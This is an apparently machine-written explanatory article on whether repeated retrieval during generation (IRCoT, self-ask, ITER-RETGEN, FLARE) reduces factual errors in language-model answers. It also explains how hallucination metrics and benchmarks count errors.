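# Whether repeated retrieval during generation reduces factual errors in language model answers

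## What retrieval loops are and how factual errors are counted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from a document collection or the web before or while it writes an answer. In the most common arrangement, single retrieval, the system searches once on the user's question and the model then writes the whole answer. In a retrieval loop, text that the model has already written can trigger another search before the answer is complete. Both arrangements are meant to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or have no support in the source it relies on or cites. In *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, a tutorial that draws on some 2,000 papers, Dong, Sharma and colleagues conclude that current RAG techniques "significantly reduce but do not eliminate hallucination risk". How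 much of that reduction comes from repeated searches rather than from a single search depends a good deal on which errors are counted.

### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this stage creates pressure towards false statements even when every training document is true. Their proof links two tasks: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that writes can also judge, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Frequent mistakes in judging then imply frequent mistakes in writing:

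$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false. err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when judging whether statements are true, on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at the cut-off, and next-word training tends to make it small. With birthdays, for example, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and err_iiv is large because no pattern lets a model infer a birthday it has never seen.

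For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests counteract it. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses no points by guessing. Retrieval helps much more with missing facts than with guessing. A passage can supply a date that the training text contained once or never, but the model can still guess when the search returns nothing useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same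 work, notes that its error analysis also applies to models that search.

### One search, one answer

The search component, or retriever, takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages. Before any query arrives, indexing software cuts the documents into passages and organises them for searching. The oldest approach matches words, and its standard example is BM25. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BM25 as a strong baseline that needs little computation but cannot connect a query with a passage that makes the same point in different words. Dense retrievers instead turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's.

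Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write single retrieval as

$$y = \text{LM}([D_x,\, x])$$

where *x* is the user's question, *D_x* the passages that the retriever returns for it, and *y* the complete answer. The square brackets mean that the system joins the passages and the question into one input. This works well when the question itself contains what the retriever needs. "What is the capital of Peru?" is a perfectly good search query.

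"Why did the founder of Versus die?" is a multi-hop question, one whose answer needs facts from two or more passages, and you need one fact to know what to look up next. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a test set built from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. The page on Versus, a fashion line, names Gianni Versace as the founder, and his own page gives the cause of death. The reference answer is "shot". *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines a "hop" as a move between texts, not a step of inference.

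A search using the question's own words has a fair chance of finding the page on Versus but a poorer chance of finding the biography. The question does not contain the name Gianni Versace, and a word-matching retriever cannot match "die" to "shot and killed". "Versus" is also common in court cases and sports fixtures, so irrelevant pages can fill the top of the results. A dense retriever should handle the paraphrase better, but the name would still be missing from its query.

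A single search might still find the biography if it returned a long enough list of passages. In the early experiments, though, Jiang and colleagues gave their model only two documents per search on this test set, the most that would fit into its input. A large model may also have learned how Versace died in training, since the murder was world news. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying difficulty more generally in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems in which the model directs the search: what the later steps need depends on what the earlier steps find, and a single search happens before any of them.

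### The general form of a loop

Jiang and colleagues also give a general form for retrieval during generation. At step *t* the system does two things:

$$q_t = \text{qry}(x,\, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad y_t = \text{LM}([D_{q_t},\, x,\, y_{<t}])$$

At each step *t*, the system makes a query *q_t* from the question *x* and the text written so far, *y_{<t}*. The retriever returns passages for that query, and the model writes the next stretch of the answer, *y_t*, with those passages in its context. At the first step there is no earlier text, so the query is just the question. Single retrieval is the case in which the loop runs once and the model writes the whole answer in that step.

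On the Versus question, the first search retrieves the page on the fashion line, and the model writes that its founder was Gianni Versace. The second query can then include his name and retrieve his biography, and the model finishes the answer by writing that he was shot. An early mistake can also misdirect a later search, which cannot happen with a single search. The Versus page also mentions Gianni's sister Donatella, and if the model names her as the founder, the second search retrieves her biography instead of his.

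Retrieval loops differ in when they search and what query they use. Some search at fixed intervals, after every sentence or every few words. Others use a trigger, a rule or signal that determines whether to search at a given point. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues proposed, searches when a draft of the next sentence contains low-probability words. Self-RAG is a model trained to trigger searches for evidence and grade the results. The query can be the sentence just written, a guess at the next one, or a separate question such as "How did Gianni Versace die?"

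Retrieval loops also differ in what they keep. Jiang and colleagues discard earlier passages at each step to save space, so the content of the first page remains only in the sentence the model wrote from it. Mishra and colleagues instead describe a working memory that accumulates the results of every search. This preserves the evidence but lengthens the input, and models often overlook relevant material in the middle of long inputs.

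A loop can check whether a passage is relevant before the model uses it, or whether the finished sentence follows from the passage. It can also use the retrieved passages without either check. Every loop needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest loops stop when the answer ends. In the scheme of Mishra and colleagues, the model can search, reason or stop, and a limit on the number of steps ends the loop if the model never selects "stop".

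Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order of steps in advance, including any loops, whereas in an agent the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. Agents include search agents, which are models that write their own queries and read the results before deciding whether to search again.

### What the scores count

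Most experiments on retrieval loops report one of three scores for short answers. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalisation, which usually means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. A correct answer that is worded differently scores zero, as "gunshot wounds" does for the Versus question, where the reference is "shot".

Answer inclusion is a looser measure that gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. If the reference answer is "shot", then "A gunman shot him in Miami" passes, and so does the noncommittal "either someone shot him or he fell ill". When a question has several reference answers, the score is the share of them that the output contains. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) calls this correctness recall.

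Token F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "shot", the correct answer "shot and killed" has a precision of one third and a recall of one, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A wrong answer can score higher than this if most of its words match the reference. For example, "15 July 1979" scores 0.67 when the reference is "15 July 1997".

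All three scores measure only the short answer. For example, if a model writes that Gianni Versace founded Versus in 1979 and died of gunshot wounds, then gives "shot" as its final answer, it gets a perfect exact match score even though the founding date is wrong by ten years.

FActScore addresses this problem for longer texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a chosen source. For an answer *y* with the set of atomic facts *A_y*, and a source *C*, the score is

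$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)*, the share of facts in an answer that the source supports, over the prompts that the model answers. If Wikipedia supports three of four facts in a biography, the biography scores 75%. The method assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. But a minor date still counts as much as the cause of death, and a true statement counts against the model if the source leaves it out. Their checkers rejected a sentence about the actor Kang Ji-hwan's charitable donations because his page does not mention any.

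Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so most later work uses an automatic version. One language model splits the text into facts, a retriever finds passages for each fact, and a second model labels the fact true or false. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also extracts facts and then validates them. Min and colleagues found that the best automatic variant came within two percentage points of the human score for a whole system, but warn that its labels for individual facts are less dependable.

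Answers with citations can also be scored on citation recall, the share of sentences that follow from the passages they cite, and citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their sentence. The judge is usually a language model trained to recognise entailment. In *ALCE*, the benchmark that introduced these versions of the measures, the automatic judge matched human annotations 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) reports that the judge cannot detect partial support, so it tends to reject citations that support only part of a sentence.

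"Hallucination rate" has no fixed formula. It can mean the share of claims that are false, the share of answers with at least one false claim, or the share of questions that a model gets wrong. Studies also differ in whether they include questions that the model declines to answer. Two hallucination rates are comparable only if these choices match.

### Correct answers without support, and the reverse

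A cited source can support a false answer or fail to support a true one, as four possible answers to the Versus question show. The web page in the third row is imaginary.

| Answer | Cited source | True? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | Gianni Versace's biography | Yes | Yes |
| Shot | The page on Versus, which gives no cause of death | Yes | No |
| Heart attack | A web page that wrongly gives this cause | No | Yes |
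| Heart attack | Gianni Versace's biography | No | No |

The first two rows pass exact match, and the first and third pass citation recall. Under the broad definition of hallucination, every row except the first contains a hallucination, so each measure misses one of the three.

We would expect the second row from a model that remembers the Versace murder and attaches whichever page the retriever returned. Cases like the third row have occurred in practice. Min and colleagues describe an answer that credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for a debut as director. The answer matched a false sentence in Wikipedia's text, while a table on Wikipedia listed one award.

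Reference grounding means that the cited source exists, and content grounding means that the source contains what the answer attributes to it. A system that cites only passages it has retrieved achieves reference grounding almost automatically. Content grounding still needs checking, and the presence of a citation is a poor substitute for that check. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI, a search engine built around a language model, 36.0% of supported sentences carried citations, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones.

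### Accuracy, abstaining and writing less

Higher accuracy in question answering is therefore only indirect evidence of fewer hallucinations. This is partly because of what short-answer scores leave out, as described above, and partly because ordinary accuracy treats declining to answer as no better than a wrong answer.

A system can have higher accuracy than another and still make more errors, if the other declines to answer some questions. If one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, it makes 40 errors. If another gets 55 right and 15 wrong and declines the remaining 30, it has lower accuracy but makes only 15 errors. Kalai and colleagues report a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions, while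 GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. A retrieval loop could produce the same pattern. If extra searches turn ten "I don't know" responses into six right answers and four wrong ones, accuracy and the number of errors both go up.

One remedy is to make errors cost something. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, then a guess with probability *p* of being right pays only when

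$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model gets its best expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and a 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, but common question-answering datasets don't do this.

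FActScore has the opposite bias. It leaves unanswered prompts out of the average and does not reward coverage, so a cautious model can raise its score by saying less. An answer with ten facts, all supported, scores 100%, while an answer with 40 facts, 32 of them supported, scores 80% even though it gives the reader more than three times as many supported facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts next to the score. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a retrieval loop has made a model more accurate or only made it say less.

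### The recurring test sets

The same eight collections of questions turn up again and again in this literature:

- Natural Questions: real queries to Google's search engine, mostly with short answers on a single Wikipedia page.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions, again with short factual answers.
- PopQA: short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
- HotpotQA: about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote to require several Wikipedia pages.
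- 2WikiMultihopQA: 192,606 questions from templates and Wikidata, including the one about Versus.
- MuSiQue: questions of two to four hops, assembled from simpler questions.
- StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, such as "Would a pear sink in water?"
- ASQA: ambiguous questions whose long answers should cover each reading. "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" might ask for a city, a sports complex or a stadium.

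Questions in the first three sets mostly need one fact each, so a second search has less to add unless the first one failed. Loops ought to help on the multi-hop sets, though that label may not fit every question in them. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes all HotpotQA questions as requiring several documents, whereas Ho and colleagues cite later analyses in which many turned out to need no multi-hop reasoning.

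Ho and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts from 2WikiMultihopQA. For questions like the Versus one, the first page must name the linking person or thing but must not contain the answer. They also ran a model designed for single-hop questions over the whole collection and put the roughly 155,000 questions it could solve into the training data. The development and test sets, with 12,576 questions each, contain only questions on which that model failed. A gain from a second search is therefore easier to interpret on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA, although a model can still answer from memory.

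## Retrieving again after each step or draft

The simplest retrieval loops search at fixed points, whether or not the model needs more information. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 established this approach. IRCoT searches after each sentence of reasoning, self-ask after each sub-question, and ITER-RETGEN after each complete draft.

### How the three methods work

IRCoT builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, used each sentence of that reasoning as a search query:

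1. The retriever takes the user's question and returns a few paragraphs (two to eight, depending on the setting).
2. The model reads the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its own earlier sentences, then continues the reasoning. The system keeps only the first new sentence.
3. That sentence becomes the next query, and the results join the collection, which can hold 15 paragraphs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the loop reaches eight steps.
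5. The model reads the question again with the whole collection and writes a fresh answer.

On the Versus question, the first search might return the page on the fashion line, and the model writes "Gianni Versace founded Versus." The system keeps only the first sentence the model writes at each step, so if the model goes on to say that he died of a heart attack, the system discards that claim. It then searches with the first sentence, and Versace's name brings up his biography. The model can now write that a gunman shot him in Miami. The system searches once more, with that sentence, before the model writes "So the answer is: shot" and the loop ends. The last search added nothing, but the system ran it anyway because it searches on a fixed schedule.

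The second query in this example names Gianni Versace but does not mention his death, so paragraphs about his career may rank above the one about his murder. Self-ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with this by having the model write an explicit follow-up question, such as "How did Gianni Versace die?" The system searches on that question, and the model answers it from the results. These steps repeat until the model stops writing follow-up questions and gives its final answer.

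ITER-RETGEN lets the model finish a whole answer before searching again. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, joined the previous draft to the question and used both as the query. In the notation of the general loop, each round is

$$y_t = \text{LM}([D_{y_{t-1}\,\|\,x},\; x])$$

where *y_{t−1}* ∥ *x* is the previous draft joined to the question *x*. There is no draft before the first round, so that round is ordinary single retrieval. In later rounds the model reads the new paragraphs and the question but not its old draft. A false statement in one draft can therefore affect the next draft only by changing what the retriever returns.

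| Method | Possible second query | What the model reads next | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Gianni Versace founded Versus. | All paragraphs and reasoning so far | At "answer is:" or after eight steps |
| Self-ask | How did Gianni Versace die? | All paragraphs, sub-questions and answers so far | When the model asks nothing further |
| ITER-RETGEN | Why did the founder of Versus die? Gianni Versace founded Versus. He died of a heart attack. | The new paragraphs only | After a preset number of drafts |

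### Why generated text can improve a query

All three second queries contain a name that is not in the user's question. Such names are the main argument for searching with generated text, because the model's first attempt often supplies the person, place or work that links the question to the missing passage. Tang and colleagues give another reason, which motivates a related method called HyDE. A passage usually looks more like an answer than a question, so a made-up answer can match it better than the question does.

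Shao and colleagues measured how often the retrieved paragraphs mentioned the correct answer. On HotpotQA, the rate rose from 49.5% when the query was the question alone to 66.1% when it included a draft. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it rose from 29.0% to 45.2%. Third and later rounds added very little.

A draft can improve the next search even if its answer is wrong. For one HotpotQA question, the model had to find the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The first search found the team's page, which names the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and a page about a different arena with 5,948 seats. The model combined the two and answered 5,948. Because its draft also named the right arena, the second search found that arena's page, and the model corrected the figure to 3,677.

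This worked because the mistake was in the number, not the name. A wrong name, such as Donatella's on the Versus question, sends the next search to the wrong page. Tang and colleagues point out that a retriever will match generated text whether or not the documents support it. Shao and colleagues examined 20 HotpotQA answers that were marked wrong after two rounds of ITER-RETGEN, and found that five were correct. In ten of the other 15, completely wrong reasoning in the first draft had misdirected the second search.

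IRCoT uses only the last generated sentence as its query. If that sentence names the wrong person, nothing else in the query points to the right one, although the model still has the paragraphs retrieved earlier. ITER-RETGEN has some protection against this because it includes the original question in every query, which can bring back the first page.

### The original gains over a single search

The original results are now mainly of historical interest because Trivedi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. They tested it on 500 questions from each set. The scores below are token F1.

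| Test set | No search | One search | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

The single search could also return up to 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT's advantage did not come simply from giving the model more to read. But the largest gain was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the collection being searched was rather small. Trivedi and colleagues assembled it from the 430,225 paragraphs that accompany the test set's questions, whereas the HotpotQA collection has over five million.

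Each question in the IIRC dataset is about a given passage, but answering it requires facts from other Wikipedia pages. IRCoT found far more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search did, but GPT-3's answers did not improve. GPT-3 scored slightly higher with no search at all, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that it had already learned much of the material.

The IRCoT paper also measured factual errors directly, which few of these early experiments did. The researchers read the model's reasoning on 40 questions from each test set and counted the questions where it contained at least one false statement. Compared with a single search, IRCoT reduced that number by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The samples are small, and the count treats reasoning with one false statement the same as reasoning with five. Still, the count is closer to a measure of hallucination than any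 of the F1 scores.

Trivedi and colleagues list self-ask's original scores as 40.1% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15.2% on the two-hop questions in MuSiQue. Those runs used Google's search engine and were reported without a single-search score for comparison. Shao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they re-ran self-ask with the same model (GPT-3.5) and retriever as ITER-RETGEN. They report the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. Bamboogle is a set of 125 multi-hop questions.

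| Test set | One search, answer only | One search, with reasoning | Self-ask | ITER-RETGEN, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.3 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.6 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MuSiQue (two-hop) | 26.5 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 41.0 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 59.2 |

Most of self-ask's apparent advantage over a single search comes from reasoning in writing, which does not require a second search. Self-ask scores 11 to 16 points higher than a single search followed by an answer with no written reasoning. But when the model writes out its reasoning after the single search, self-ask is clearly ahead only on MuSiQue, and it is behind on HotpotQA and Bamboogle.

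ITER-RETGEN's second round beats a single search with reasoning on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 5.7 points. On Bamboogle, the gain amounts to two questions. The retrieved paragraphs mention the answer 14 to 17 points more often, a much larger increase. One likely reason for the gap is that a draft containing the right answer retrieves paragraphs that mention it, which raises the retrieval score on questions the model would have gotten right anyway.

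More recent models still benefit from scheduled searches. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested IRCoT with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers). Compared with a single search, IRCoT raised F1 from 66.2 to 71.8 on MuSiQue, from 69.4 to 73.5 on HotpotQA and from 66.9 to 72.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It needed about four searches per question, and with a smaller version of the model, the average time per MuSiQue question rose from 13.2 to 18.7 seconds.

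Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival to IRCoT that searches only when the model seems uncertain. It reached 77.8 on MuSiQue with about two searches per question. If that result holds up, much of IRCoT's searching is unnecessary.

### A loop against perfect evidence

A retrieval loop can help by finding better passages or by making the model work through the problem in stages, and the experiments above don't separate these effects. Giving the model all the right passages at the start can separate them, because it leaves nothing to find. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. The questions came from research papers, the chemical database PubChem and Wikipedia, and each has a short answer, usually the name of a substance or class of substances.

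The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 under three conditions. With no context, the model answered from memory. With gold context, it received the exact paragraphs the question was written from, all at once. In the third condition, the model had to begin by searching on the question. After each search it wrote a partial answer, then either wrote a new query or finished, with a limit of five searches. Because only the first search was required, the model had more control over retrieval than in IRCoT.

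A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer named the right thing. The averages below come from the study's figures for individual models.

| Model type | No context | Gold context | Loop | Gain of loop over gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-reasoning models | 31.8% | 62.6% | 78.0% | 15.4 points |
| Seven reasoning models | 40.2% | 72.8% | 82.5% | 9.7 points |

Every model scored higher with the retrieval loop than with the gold paragraphs. The gain was largest for GPT-4o, at 25.6 points, and smallest for Mistral Large, at 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest with the loop, at 87.7%.

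These averages cover all the questions, including those that a model could answer from memory. Astaraki and colleagues removed the latter, model by model, only for their analysis of failures. Nor do they give accuracy by number of hops. They report instead how many questions defeated all eleven models:

| Hops | No context | Gold context | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 21 | 4 |
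| 3 | 85 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 102 | 29 | 13 |

The loop left fewer questions unsolved at every depth. The improvement on one-hop questions, in the first row, is odd because these questions need only one fact, which the gold paragraph should contain. The loop must therefore help in some way other than finding the next link in a chain.

When given the gold paragraphs, the non-reasoning models had mostly written just the answer, in about ten words, while the retrieval loop made them write partial answers along the way. Astaraki and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up test in which they gave three models the gold paragraphs again, with instructions to break the question down and reason step by step.

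| Model | Gold context | Gold context with reasoning | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

The instruction to reason closed roughly four fifths of the gap in each case, the same pattern as in the self-ask comparison. The remaining advantage over evidence that was supposed to be ideal is three or four points, without a significance test. That is still surprising, but it is much smaller than in the headline figures.

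Astaraki and colleagues attribute the advantage to retrieving evidence in stages. At each step, the model works with a small amount of useful text, revises its working answer and searches for what that answer lacks. They compare this to reducing the load on a person's working memory.

The part about small amounts of text seems inconsistent with their own set-up. Each search returned ten passages of up to 220 words, and the model also saw the best passages from earlier searches. Few of the gold contexts were longer than 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the loop generally gave the model more to read than the gold contexts did. They also found that the questions only the loop solved were not concentrated among those with long gold contexts. Revising the answer in stages may well help, but the extra passages may also have contained useful background that the gold paragraphs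 left out.

### How the chemistry loop failed

To study the failures, Astaraki and colleagues kept only the questions that each model had got wrong from memory. A language model then compared the record of every run with the known chain of facts. Four problems stood out:

- **Missing evidence.** If the loop never found a passage for one of the hops, average accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 77.9% when it found something for every hop.
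- **Fixation on a similar substance.** Sometimes the searches settled on the wrong chemical family, such as benzylic compounds when the question needed phenoxyl ones. Accuracy in those runs was 30.9%, against 84.8% in the others.
- **Stopping too early.** Models that finished without enough evidence were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those that stopped at a sensible point. Searching for too long cost money but made little difference to accuracy.
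- **Misusing good evidence.** In 87.3% of wrong answers, the right answer was somewhere in the retrieved text. One question asked for a field of study, and the passages named uranium chemistry, but the model answered "actinide chemistry", which is broader.

Hard questions probably make both the problem and a wrong answer more likely, so the accuracy differences overstate what fixing any one problem would achieve. The last item most weakens the case for more searching, because in 58.6% of wrong answers the loop had already found evidence for every hop, and another search was unlikely to supply anything missing.

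On average, searching in the loop also led models to give wrong answers to 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. For Mistral Large, the figure was 14.1%.

The models also did not always use the names they had found. GPT-4o's second query left out every key substance from its first partial answer 47.2% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model dropping a weak first guess, but the count is equally consistent with the model failing to carry over a good one.

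On hallucination, the study measures only one kind of error, a wrong final answer. Models made fewer of these errors with the loop than with the gold paragraphs. But the study did not test an ordinary single search, so it cannot show how many errors a loop removes compared with a single search. The judge also checked only for the right name and ignored any other claims in the text. Since the loop made models write far more (GPT-4o went from about 10 tokens per question to about 450), the total number of false statements could have risen while accuracy improved.

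Some correct answers also had little support in the retrieved passages. When the loop covered at least 80% of the hops but the passages supported fewer than 40% of the sentences in the partial answers, 66.7% of final answers were still correct. In one three-hop example, the model's answer, "a coordination polymer", was correct and counted as a success, although no search had returned anything on the helicene (a spiral-shaped molecule) that linked the first fact to the last.

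## How FLARE searches when the next sentence looks uncertain

IRCoT searches after every sentence and uses the sentence just written as its query. In FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation), Jiang and colleagues instead had the model draft its next sentence, searched only if the model gave a low probability to any token in the draft, and built the query from the draft.

FLARE should give the second search a better query on the Versus question. Once the model has written that Gianni Versace founded Versus, IRCoT searches with that sentence, which doesn't mention his death. FLARE first drafts the next sentence, perhaps "Gianni Versace was shot and killed in Miami Beach on July 15, 1997". If the model is unsure of the date, FLARE searches with the draft, and most of its words match the biography even if the date is wrong.

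The design assumes that a model should search only when it lacks the knowledge it needs, because unnecessary passages can distract it. It also assumes that a low probability indicates missing knowledge, which is only sometimes true.

### From draft to finished sentence

FLARE begins with an ordinary search on the user's question, and the model writes its first sentence with those passages in its context. After that, FLARE repeats these steps until the answer ends:

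1. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the answer so far, without any retrieved passages.
2. The system looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in the draft.
3. If every probability is at least a threshold θ, the draft goes into the answer unchanged.
4. If any probability is below θ, the system turns the draft into one or more queries and searches.
5. The model writes the sentence again with the new passages in its context, and this version goes into the answer.

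In the notation of the general loop, with *ŝ_t* for the draft, the rule is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta \\ \text{LM}([D_{q_t},\, x,\, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The confidence threshold θ controls how often FLARE searches, from never after the first search when θ is 0 to every sentence when θ is 1. Jiang and colleagues used separate development questions to choose θ, setting it to 0.4 for StrategyQA and 0.8 for their other test sets.

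A single token with a probability below θ is enough to trigger a search, so longer sentences trigger searches more often. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below θ, a ten-token sentence would trigger a search 18% of the time and a 40-token sentence 55% of the time.

Because the model drafts without passages, the probabilities reflect its training and the text it has already written. For the same reason, FLARE provides no source for a sentence accepted at step 3. FLARE also doesn't check the rewritten sentence at step 5. It keeps the rewrite even if the model misinterprets the new passages or gives the rewrite a lower probability than the draft.

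FLARE discards earlier passages to stay within the input limit of text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Jiang and colleagues used. On 2WikiMultihopQA, eight worked examples, each with its own retrieved passages, already took up part of that space. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a present-day version could keep every passage, though it would have to process them again at each step.

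### One sentence, two thresholds

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he actually attended the University of Delaware. The probabilities below are invented to show how FLARE would treat that draft.

| Token | Invented probability | Below θ = 0.8? | Below β = 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 0.98 | No | No |
| Biden | 0.99 | No | No |
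| attended | 0.62 | Yes | No |
| the | 0.88 | No | No |
| University | 0.93 | No | No |
| of | 0.97 | No | No |
| Pennsylvania | 0.21 | Yes | Yes |

Two tokens fall below θ, and either would trigger a search. "Pennsylvania" has a low probability because the model spreads its probability across several universities. "Attended" has a fairly low probability because "studied at" or "graduated from" would fit just as well, so FLARE might have searched here even if the model had given the right university a high probability.

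If the system searched with the whole draft, the word "Pennsylvania" might bring up pages that connect Biden with that university, where he later held an honorary professorship, and the model could treat them as support for the draft. FLARE therefore uses a second threshold, β, to determine which parts of the draft are too doubtful to search with. Jiang and colleagues set β at 0.4 on every test set and tried two ways of using it.

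The first method is masking, which deletes every token with a probability below β. Here it deletes only "Pennsylvania", so the query becomes "Joe Biden attended the University of". This fragment still works as a query because a word-matching retriever does not depend on grammar.

The second is to generate a question for each doubtful span, an unbroken run of tokens with probabilities below β. The system gives another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the user's request and the answer so far, and prompts it to write a question that the span answers. In this example the question could be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If a draft has several doubtful spans, the system searches once for each question and interleaves the results into one ranked list.

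Suppose the search returns Biden's biography. The model rewrites the sentence as "Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware", and FLARE then drafts the next sentence.

If "Pennsylvania" instead had a probability of 0.5, it would trigger a search but would not be masked, so the query would contain the wrong university. If "Pennsylvania" had a probability of 0.95 and "attended" had 0.85, FLARE would accept the false sentence without searching. Every later draft would then build on that sentence, because FLARE never revises finished sentences.

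### Asking the model to request its own searches

Jiang and colleagues also tried a version without a probability threshold, which they call FLARE-instruct. Its prompt contains answers with search requests in square brackets, then worked examples of the task, and then an instruction to combine the two skills. In one example, an answer about the flag of Ghana breaks off after "Red is for" to request a search for "Ghana flag red meaning", then continues with "the blood of martyrs". When the model writes a request, the system pauses generation, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context.

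The model tended to generate too few search requests, so the researchers added 2.0 to its raw score for the opening bracket that begins every request, which multiplies the odds of a request at any given point by about 7.4 (*e*²). When the model generated too many requests, they disrupted its answer, so the system deleted each request from the text after using it and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

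Even with these adjustments, FLARE-instruct did much worse than the version with a threshold. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to unreliable queries from a model they could prompt but not train. Later search agents are often trained to generate queries.

### The 2023 results

The experiments date from spring 2023 and used at most 500 questions from each test set (229 from StrategyQA). The researchers searched Wikipedia with BM25 for every test set except WikiAsp, where the model must summarise a topic under given headings, such as the academics and history of Echo School in Oregon. WikiAsp's reference summaries come from Wikipedia, so the researchers used Bing instead and blocked Wikipedia and its mirror sites.

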